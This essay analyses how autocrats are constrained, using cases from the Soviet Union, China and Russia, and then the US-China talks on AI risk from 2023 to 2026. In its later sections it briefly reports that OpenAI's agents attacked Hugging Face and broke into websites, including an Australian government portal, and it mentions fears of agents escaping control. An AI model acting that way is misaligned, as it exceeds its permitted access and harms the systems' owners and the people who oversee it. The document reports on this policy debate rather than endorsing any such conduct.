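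Kreps and colleagues expect presidents, especially Democrats, to turn more to executive agreements as the parties grow further apart, because the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty are getting harder to win. A foreign government that signs an executive agreement has to consider who might win the next American election. It may reasonably offer less in return for a promise that could last only until then, or ask to receive its benefits early.

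## Who constrains leaders in autocracies

A government that signs an agreement with the United States knows when the next presidential election will be. China holds no comparable election, and Russian elections do not put Vladimir Putin's job at risk. Voters cannot remove autocrats, but generals, security chiefs and party officials can remove many of them, and most autocrats have some reason to fear an angry public. How much this limits them varies widely from one autocracy to another.

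### When officials can remove a dictator

Fearon expected public threats to work better for democracies, because their leaders usually have more to fear at home. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that an election is only one way of punishing a leader. She argued that an autocrat can incur audience costs too, provided that:

- people inside the regime are able and willing to act together to remove him;
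- they think worse of a leader who makes a threat and retreats than of one who never made it;
- foreign governments can see that he might fall.

Weeks saw no reason why officials in a dictatorship should forgive lost credibility or incompetence more readily than voters do.

Acting together against a leader is harder. Weeks compares it to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, so a hunter who doubts the others does better to catch rabbits alone. An official who wants the leader gone would join a plot that was going to succeed, but he cannot safely ask his colleagues what they think because one of them may report him.

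Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gains 10 if he joins a plot against the leader and it succeeds, but loses 50 if it fails, because the leader controls the secret police and will jail him. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 83 per cent. If a party committee controls the police and he would lose only a promotion, a loss of 5, he should join at anything above 33 per cent. If he owes his career to the leader and would lose it under a successor, he gains nothing from success and should not join.

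A leader is therefore safest when he personally controls the security services and appointments to high office. North Korea's Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave powerful posts to relatives. In Argentina, by contrast, the officers of the ruling junta ousted three of their leaders between 1976 and 1983.

Weeks classified regimes on this basis, mostly using categories from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In *single-party* and *military* regimes, the party or the officer corps has a say over careers and policing. In *personalist* regimes, the leader decides both. Weeks similarly separated monarchies in which princes hold the main ministries and can restrain the king from those in which the king rules alone. She also set apart new democracies and dictatorships less than three years old, because foreigners cannot yet tell who can remove whom.

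### Testing the argument on disputes since 1946

To test this, Weeks used a data set of military disputes between states and took those from 1946 to 1999. She looked at whether the target of a threat or attack responded with military action of its own, on the assumption that a target is less likely to resist a threat it believes. When she compared democracies with all autocracies together, democracies met less resistance, as earlier researchers had found. Most of the difference disappeared once she separated the autocracies by type. These are her estimates after controlling for military strength, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute:

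| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target responded with force |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The estimates are imprecise, and only personalist regimes and very new dictatorships differed from democracies by more than chance would readily explain. Weeks checked whether personalist regimes were simply the poorest or least democratic autocracies, and the result held. It also held when she left out the Soviet Union, China and other states with many disputes.

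Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, object to the data. They found that the dispute datasets researchers normally use contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many entries record a use of force with no demand attached. A threat can also fail without the target fighting back, because the target may simply refuse to give way. When Downes and Sechser used data designed to record whether threats succeed, they found no advantage for democracies.

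This criticism also applies to Weeks's study, which used one of the same collections. Both studies conclude that democracies have no special advantage. Weeks thinks this is because most autocrats, like presidents, can put their own careers at risk by making a threat, but Downes and Sechser's result would be the same if hardly any leader could.

Snyder and Borghard lean towards the more sceptical reading. They argue that authoritarian leaders who receive threats from democracies do not see audience costs as the theory requires, partly because their own understanding is limited. If Khrushchev, with an embassy in Washington and American newspapers every day, could overlook Kennedy's political troubles before the Cuban crisis, an American president could easily overlook a quarrel inside the Politburo. Weeks would answer that the president only has to know that the Soviet leader can be overthrown,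 not the details of any quarrel.

### Khrushchev's colleagues

The Soviet Union after Stalin fits her argument better than any other nuclear power. In 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev, and he survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. The plotters of October 1964 first secured majorities in both bodies, the support of regional party officials and the cooperation of the KGB, the security service. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to stop them. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards, so they had risked little by removing him.

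Foreigners could see that Khrushchev was vulnerable. In September 1961 *The Times* of London asked whether a "military clique" was pressing him, and in November 1962 it reported criticism at home of his retreat from Cuba. The following spring it said that he faced a crisis and then, in May, that he would keep his job, which he did for another 17 months.

It is less clear that Khrushchev fell because he had backed down over Cuba. The charges his colleagues prepared included the Cuban adventure, but they had many other complaints, including poor harvests, repeated reorganisations of the party and his habit of making decisions without them. His cuts to the army had also annoyed the generals. His removal is good evidence that Soviet officials could punish a leader, but much weaker evidence that they punished him for making an empty threat.

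Khrushchev had to justify the Cuban settlement to these men. His aide Troyanovsky recalled that the Soviet leadership was meeting on 28 October 1962 when Dobrynin's report arrived with the American promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The officials best placed to overthrow Khrushchev therefore knew that he had obtained something in return for his retreat, while Soviet citizens and Fidel Castro did not. An autocrat could keep a concession secret from the public and still share it with the people whose consent he needed. Khrushchev's story about having to talk his ministers into three test-ban inspections, if true, suggests that he needed their consent on that issue too.

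### The Soviet generals

The armed forces had the most influence over Soviet arms control. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, describes the institutions that prepared Soviet positions from SALT onwards: the Central Committee staff, the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB and the commission that ran the arms industry. Their representatives tried to agree on a position before the Politburo saw it. In effect, they ratified offers in advance, without a vote or a published record, and a reluctant defence ministry could hold up an offer before it reached the Americans.

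The generals also controlled information about Soviet weapons, and some of the Soviet diplomats at SALT I did not officially know what weapons their own country had. General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of the Soviet diplomats, who had no need to know about them. The two delegations used American figures for Soviet forces. On the American side, Smith's delegation did not know about Kissinger's offers.

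Mikhail Gorbachev faced the same institutions and replaced the people who ran them. In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and other senior officers. That December he signed the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union gave up the Oka, a new missile, even though Soviet officers put its range below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres.

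Obama won support for New START by funding weapons laboratories, because he could not replace hostile senators. Gorbachev could quickly replace a minister, which made agreement easier in the short run but did not increase the armed forces' support for his policy. Dmitry Yazov, whom he appointed defence minister after Mathias Rust's 1987 flight to Moscow, joined the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

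### The movement that stopped the tests in Kazakhstan

Ordinary people had almost no part in constraining Soviet leaders until the last years of the Soviet Union. From 1949 the Soviet military tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, first in the open air and later underground. No newspaper would print the fears of people who lived nearby about radiation, and they had no opposition candidate to vote for.

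In early 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his poems on television, used the broadcast to denounce the testing and call for a public meeting. The movement that followed called itself Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with Americans protesting at the Nevada test site. It held large rallies and collected many signatures. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in Kazakhstan after 1989, and in 1991 the republic's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site.

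The movement deserves much of the credit for ending the tests in Kazakhstan. The military held its next and last test, in 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya instead. The usual explanations for Soviet restraint in these years, such as Gorbachev's own interest in a test ban and the shortage of money, apply to the whole country, so they do not explain the change of site. But the campaign depended on political changes that Gorbachev had already made. He had loosened censorship; ten years earlier, the television station would have cut Suleimenov off. Suleimenov was also standing in the 1989 elections, the first in decades to offer Soviet voters a real choice of candidates. Local leaders soon found it useful to side with the protesters against Moscow.

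### Nationalist protest in China

Nationalist protesters in China usually want their government to be tougher with other countries. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that a government can use such protests to show that it means what it says. Allowing protests is risky because the demonstrators may turn against the government, and breaking up a patriotic march can also hurt the government. A government that intends to compromise would therefore prefer to keep people from protesting. Foreigners can infer that a government that allows protests is prepared to stand firm, and that one that stops them early wants to reduce tensions.

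Two crises with the United States illustrate the difference. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, and the Chinese authorities let crowds besiege American diplomatic buildings for days. In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet, killing its pilot. This time the authorities kept students off the streets, and China released the American crew after 11 days.

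Public anger may strengthen an autocracy's threats even without street protests. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb, 2026) reconstructs the 2012 confrontation in which China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that the Philippines also claims. Chubb concludes that online anger helped deter the Philippines from resisting. The anger drew attention to China's threats and made them vivid. Because the state was visibly managing the anger, foreigners could also believe it would subside if they did as Beijing wanted.

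Chubb's reasoning partly undercuts Weiss's. The more easily a government can stop a protest, the more reassuring the protest is, but the less convincing it is as evidence of resolve. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (2023) notes that Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although it has extensive means of controlling public opinion. Negotiators probably sometimes exaggerate this limit. Snyder and Borghard would not call the political damage from looking weak to a nationalist public an audience cost, since it does not depend on a threat.

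Foreign specialists take Chinese anger seriously, but it does not make them more willing to give in. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in countries including Japan, India, Vietnam and the Philippines. They assessed a hypothetical crisis before and after Beijing "went public" with a threat, online outrage and street demonstrations. Afterwards they thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but their policy preferences mostly shifted against Beijing's interests. The respondents were advisers and former officials answering a questionnaire, and a minister with ships at sea in a real crisis might be more cautious.

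### What Chinese citizens would forgive

Surveys can measure how the Chinese public might react if its government backed down. Weiss later drew on five surveys of Chinese attitudes, including one of 5,445 internet users. Respondents were more hawkish than dovish overall, and young people were more hawkish than their elders. Internet users and elites were the most inclined to want a tough policy, which is a reason to doubt that well-informed Chinese officials will quietly restrain an excitable public.

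Researchers test whether people would punish a broken threat, which hawkish opinions alone do not show, with the kind of experiment that Michael Tomz ran on Americans. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of a government that made a threat or a commitment and then failed to honour it. The respondents were worried about China's international reputation. The finding on commitments is especially relevant to arms control because much of the other research is about threats of force.

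In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval of restraint rose when the government presented it as a step towards future success, or invoked the injustices that China had suffered from foreigners. A Chinese leader who wants to compromise therefore has an incentive to sound fierce without explicitly threatening force.

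The wording of a retreat matters in other ways. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan in 2015 and varied how their leaders justified not using force:

| Reason for not using force | Effect on the public's hostility |
|---|---|
| Threatening economic sanctions instead | Could reduce it |
| China is by nature a peaceful country | Could reduce it |
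| War would damage China's economic development | Could reduce it |
| The United Nations has offered to mediate | Could reduce it |
| The United States has made military threats | Could increase it |

The result for American threats supports Kurizaki's argument that publicity makes a threat harder to give in to. An American president who wants Beijing to back down would do better to warn Chinese leaders privately and let them explain the retreat as prudence. Quek and Johnston also point to evidence that Chinese leaders prefer to keep their options open in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deliberately use public anger to make it harder for themselves to back down.

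Their behaviour suggests that they usually manage it. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, studied three decades of confrontations in the South China Sea and elsewhere. He argues that China tends to back down, with heavy rhetoric, when it risks a major conflict and to push forward when it expects little resistance. Weiss and Dafoe's respondents were willing to accept something close to this mix of tough talk and retreat.

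Respondents in China may not say what they think. An essay in China Leadership Monitor compares the survey interviewer to a stranger at the door who asks about income, family and trust in the Communist Party. Anonymity helps, and experiments are less vulnerable than ordinary polls because they compare groups who are equally nervous, but the problem remains. For example, if 40 per cent of people privately disapprove of an empty threat and 20 per cent disapprove of inaction without one, but half the critics in each group keep quiet, the survey will show 20 per cent and 10 per cent. The measured difference will be 10 points instead of 20.

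Self-censorship would therefore make these experiments understate the penalty for broken threats. It could also make them overstate hawkishness, because it is safe to tell a stranger that China should stand up to Japan. Even without these biases, the experiments would not show what disapproving citizens can do. Li and Chen collected interviews and other evidence that citizens have several ways to express disapproval, but that is much less than the power to remove a general secretary.

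### Xi, Putin and the end of collective leadership

If the main constraint on an autocrat comes from his colleagues, it weakens as he gains control of their careers. Xi Jinping inherited a system in which senior leaders shared power to some degree and retired on schedule. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as head of the Communist Party. In 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

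According to Weeks, foreigners can use repeated purges to judge whether a leader rules alone. This evidence is ambiguous, because a leader who felt perfectly safe would have less reason to purge anyone. But the survivors of each successful purge learn what would happen to them if they plotted and failed. By Weeks's tests, Xi looks much closer to a personalist ruler than his recent predecessors did, even though China remains a single-party state with committees that could in principle replace him.

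On 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin called the members of his Security Council to a podium one by one, on television, to support recognising two breakaway Ukrainian regions. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated over his words, Putin told him to speak plainly. None of the members opposed him. Neither foreign observers nor the officials themselves could have learned from the meeting who had doubts, which is the problem that would-be plotters face. The mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin did mutiny in June 2023, but no senior official publicly joined him, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

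A leader with fewer constraints at home can sign arms control agreements more easily. Brezhnev needed the defence ministry's agreement before he could offer a limit on missiles. A leader who can dismiss the minister may decide by himself, so a rival state needs to convince only him. Such a leader also loses a bargaining tool. An American diplomat can plausibly say that the Senate will never accept a clause, but few people would believe Putin if he blamed the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament.

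The same freedom makes his promises easier to break, since no colleague can stop him or punish him afterwards. Subordinates who dare not object are also unlikely to warn him that a weapons programme breaches a treaty. But he may stay in power for a long time, whereas the Iran deal did not survive a change of American president. If Xi breaks an agreement, he will probably have to live with the damage to his reputation for longer than any American president who signs one with him, which gives him some reason to keep it. That reason ends when he leaves power, and nobody outside the leadership knows who would succeed him.

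### Censorship and trust

Censorship makes it easier for autocrats to make concessions. A leader who controls the news can avoid some of the humiliation of yielding, even when foreign newspapers have reported the concession. He can keep the embarrassing terms out of the news, delete online discussion of them and claim a victory.

Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that some democracies make more credible threats than others. Voters notice that a leader has backed down only if news reaches most of them and a strong opposition has an interest in telling them. Otherwise, a foreign government has less reason to rely on the leader's promises. If a weak opposition is enough to protect an elected leader, an autocrat who has banned the opposition and owns the television stations has little to fear from most of his citizens.

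Weeks would object that the people who matter in a dictatorship don't learn about foreign policy from television. Members of a Politburo know what their leader promised and whether he did it. This is a good answer for regimes like the post-Stalin Soviet Union, if the officials care whether the promise is kept. In a personalist regime the insiders also know but cannot act on it, so neither the public nor the elite gives a foreigner much assurance.

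Even well-placed insiders may not care about a treaty the way foreigners do. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty did not allow a radar of that type there. Moscow said for years that it was for tracking spacecraft. No Soviet newspaper could contradict this, and the officials who knew better had approved the project. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a violation. By then the legislature included elected members and the press had begun to criticise the military.

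The radar was the size of a football stadium and visible from space, so the United States could find it without honest reporting in Soviet newspapers. Verifying a promise about something smaller, or about what a laboratory does indoors, would require inspectors or other technical checks to make up for the lack of a free press. Yoder and Spaniel's argument applies here too, since finding nothing suspicious is less reassuring when a state is good at hiding its plans.

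An autocrat could make a promise more believable by telling his own people about it. *People's Daily* printed the Shenzhen declaration in full, so Chinese readers know that their government has promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Li and Chen's respondents would probably disapprove if Beijing abandoned it. But the same officials who had the promise printed would decide whether readers learned that it had been abandoned.

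## Private talks on AI risk between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023 but have published very little of what they said. The public record is mostly short readouts and television interviews. A few people who attended the talks have also described them to reporters, some anonymously.

### A promise at Woodside and a disappointment in Geneva

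In November 2023, President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at a country estate in Woodside, California. They announced a plan for talks between their governments on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister also seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line, "a red phone for AI". Neither government publicly promised such a line for almost three years.

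The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the American side called them "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project, but both said they wanted to keep talking.

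Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a much gloomier account. The large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that limit which computer chips China can buy. Readers of the two polite readouts could have guessed that the sides disagreed about chips, but not that the Chinese officials had barely wanted to discuss AI risk.

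Two Biden officials have since publicly given different explanations for the failure. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the Chinese were sincere. In his view, they saw American proposals to limit any technology as a trap, and they cared more about using AI throughout their economy than about building machines that could do any intellectual task. They also thought the danger of losing control of such a machine was remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is so uninterested in such machines. He points out that Chinese AI researchers follow American work closely and complain that they lack the computing power to catch up.

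If Sullivan is right, an alarming event could change Beijing's mind. If Remler is right, Chinese officials may already understand the danger and be holding out for better terms, such as easier access to chips. Both explanations come from the American side, and a third may lie in who led each delegation. According to Geopolitechs, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and brought officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation, with the technical ministries in support. That department manages relations with Washington, and in 2024 the chip controls were among the worst sources of friction between the two countries.

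### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is much narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be complying with it, since a human would have made the decision.

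Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would prefer that the two governments agree on red lines and detailed ways of assessing the risks, and then bring in the other nuclear powers. The Lima statement contains neither these measures nor a way to check compliance. It also required little concession from either government, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

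Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

### How the talks restarted in 2026

The American attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On the Sunday before the summit, an unnamed senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

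On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the agreement by then. Trump had told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to put in place "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke more definitely of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers.

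Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The next round that the governments acknowledged took place about four months later, on 20 September in New York. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, mainly to negotiate trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, covers AI in one sentence that gives no more detail than the headline.

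Bessent gave more details on television the next day. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that the two sides had agreed to hold a formal dialogue and set up an "incident line". Bessent wanted them to agree on the leading dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who do not work for a state. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. That July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

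The two governments announced the result on 26 September, the day after Xi ended a three-day visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November. The governments also promised a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

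Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

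玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had already published a Chinese version of the agenda in an article that cited an unnamed person on the negotiating side. The article proposed a common scale for classifying AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and discussions that would include more countries. Both agendas start with practical matters, but the Chinese one would impose consequences on a government that failed to report an incident, while Bessent spoke only of the two governments alerting each other.

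### Different accounts of the same agreement

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' September readouts and shows that they match on the main points. Both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue about risks and benefits, but they disagreed about what to call the technology.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. He wrote on social media that Xi had seemed to like it too, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. Asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim about Xi. Two days later Guo still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted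 in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The name could matter if someone argued that a dialogue on superintelligence (SI), which usually means AI far more capable than people, did not cover ordinary AI systems. So far, American officials have used SI to mean AI. The disagreement is more useful as a warning about readouts, because Trump publicly claimed that Xi had agreed with him about something harmless and Beijing would not confirm even that. Outsiders should be at least as careful when an American official reports that Xi agreed to a limit on weapons.

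Two months later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

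A day later Bessent was far more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said in the interview that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. These promises differ, because a drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but probably not the second.

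| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | "Respects" the American wording | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | AI should always remain under human control | Trump: no definitions discussed. Bessent: humans involved in any military decision, or in major operations |

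Xi's phrase could be read very broadly or very narrowly, and it does not mention the armed forces. He and Trump may have agreed on more than the Chinese summary contains, since leaders often leave details out of readouts. But without a common text, outsiders cannot tell which of Bessent's two versions Xi accepted, if either. The Lima sentence is narrow, but it has fixed wording that people can quote back to the governments.

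### Did the November round take place?

The evidence available up to 24 November does not show that the promised round of talks took place. In September Bessent had expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, but the summit itself seems not to have been that round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the dialogue should discuss next, appeared on 24 November, five days after the summit, and a caption in it still described the next dialogue as due that month.

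A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the date as the 27th and says officials were preparing the round through the channels used for the trade talks, with meetings in person and online. This single report describes a plan and does not name the delegates, although Bessent and He, who chaired the September talks, would be the obvious people to lead them.

Sources count the rounds differently because they disagree about which came first. Geopolitechs calls the 2024 Geneva meeting the first government dialogue on AI, while UDN and China's commerce ministry give that description to the New York talks of September 2026. The American government described the November round as the inaugural one. Each description is defensible because the format and the officials changed each time. Those changes also mean that the two governments have had to start again more than once in under three years.

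### What unofficial talks contribute

Private experts from the two countries kept talking when officials did not. One of their dialogues, on AI and national security, began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. The participants have also worked on a shared glossary. Without one, the two sides could agree to report every "loss of control" and still expect different reports, if one side uses the term for a model that its operators cannot shut down and the other uses it for any model that disobeys an instruction.

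The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists instead of security specialists. They began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. The group met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, when the official dialogue on AI risks had stopped.

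As in other Track II talks, what the experts say does not commit their governments. If a Chinese professor proposes a limit on self-improving AI and the reaction is bad, his government can ignore him. But this also makes it hard for foreigners to know how much weight to give his views. AI Safety in China notes that the Chinese scholars it quotes do not speak for the government, although they help shape the debate there.

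Unofficial contacts can also correct one country's understanding of the other. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, core participants in Track II talks and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney said that California could move ahead while the federal government was slow. A Chinese negotiator who dealt only with Bessent might never have considered that possibility.

### From unofficial proposal to official commitment

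The Lima statement on nuclear weapons looks like the best candidate for a policy that came from these dialogues, because experts at Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi made it. But an American proposal through ordinary channels would be enough to explain the statement, since governments had been working on the same idea. In 2022 the United States published a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France took similar positions, and shortly before the Geneva talks an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

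The newsletter *AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva talks with producing the November text. Officials could have begun work on it when they met in May, but the newsletter gives no drafting history. Attendees' accounts fit poorly with this claim, because they remember the Chinese side wanting to discuss something else.

The order of events is clearer for the incident channel. Xi had apparently liked the idea in 2023, and the unnamed White House official told reporters on 10 May 2026 that Washington wanted one. Two days later Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called for ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar proposal on 14 May, and in September the governments agreed to set up a channel. Xiao and Cai were therefore supporting an idea that officials already had in mind. They may have raised it privately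 long before, but that would be hard for anyone outside those conversations to discover.

Many of the resemblances also have a simpler explanation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, anyone could see that agents might get out of control without hearing it from an academic. The influence of unofficial talks on these two commitments has been claimed but not yet documented. That could change if participants publish memoirs or governments open their files, as happened with SALT.

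Unofficial talks can be worth holding even if no wording in a communiqué can be traced to them. They have kept people in touch and produced terms that officials can use. These benefits are modest, but the talks have few downsides compared with a failed summit.

### How the talks differ from nuclear arms control

At SALT, both governments owned the weapons under discussion. Kissinger hid information from the American delegation, and Soviet generals hid it from some of their own diplomats. In the AI talks, an American official may be just as poorly informed because a company has not told him enough. Bessent said in May that the big AI companies had cooperated with the government voluntarily. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible and that the laboratories could "slow down anytime they want to". This may be a fair view of who is to blame, but it leaves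 the decision about whether to slow down to people who have no seat in the talks.

An American promise to warn Beijing about a dangerous model depends on companies warning Washington first. If a company told the government about 80 per cent of its serious incidents, and the government passed on 80 per cent of those, Beijing would learn of 64 per cent. If Chinese officials then discovered an incident that the company had never reported, they could easily suspect the American government of hiding it. The same problem exists in reverse, although Beijing has stronger means of making Chinese companies report.

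AI also changes faster than missiles did during SALT I. The SALT I delegations took 30 months to reach an agreement, and the missiles under discussion changed little in that time. In the about 34 months between the Woodside meeting and the agreement to set up an incident channel, AI companies repeatedly replaced their best models, and the main worry moved from chatbots that gave dangerous advice to agents that broke into computers by themselves. A list of dangerous systems written at Geneva would have been out of date by the time anyone signed it.

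The two delegations are now better matched in rank than they were at Geneva. Bessent and He both have direct access to their presidents, which should help when a decision is needed. But they are economic officials, and none of the three people named in the Chinese report of the New York talks is an AI specialist. Kissinger's bargaining over submarine missiles is an uncomfortable precedent for negotiating without specialists. Using trade channels also makes it easy to exchange a concession on AI safety for one on tariffs. This link could rescue a stalled negotiation, but it could also let a dispute about soybeans close a channel that both countries need in an emergency.

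The same problem is more acute with export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The rule was "directed and written" by Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Bessent, who is in charge of building trust with China over AI, also helps decide how much computing power China may use. The two jobs are compatible from an American point of view, but they must look like evidence of a trap to a Chinese negotiator who already suspects that the safety talks are one.

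Nuclear negotiators also argued over unequal forces, but neither superpower controlled the supply of parts for the other's missiles. The United States can offer to ease its chip controls in return for limits on AI, but the controls also give China a reason to bring up chips whenever the United States wants to talk about safety, as China did in Geneva.

### The companies at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, three days after the New York trade talks, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's dangers, the Associated Press reported. The briefing let the people who knew most about the newest models speak directly to 15 governments, including those of the United States and China. It also let anyone compare their promises with their companies' later actions.

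The Council could also hear from countries that the private talks leave out. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. A line between Washington and Beijing will not include Australia, so Australia depends on one of them to pass on a warning. It can ask to speak at the Council even when it is not a member. Cai wants a larger role for developing countries for similar reasons, and argues that AI governance should not become a closed club.

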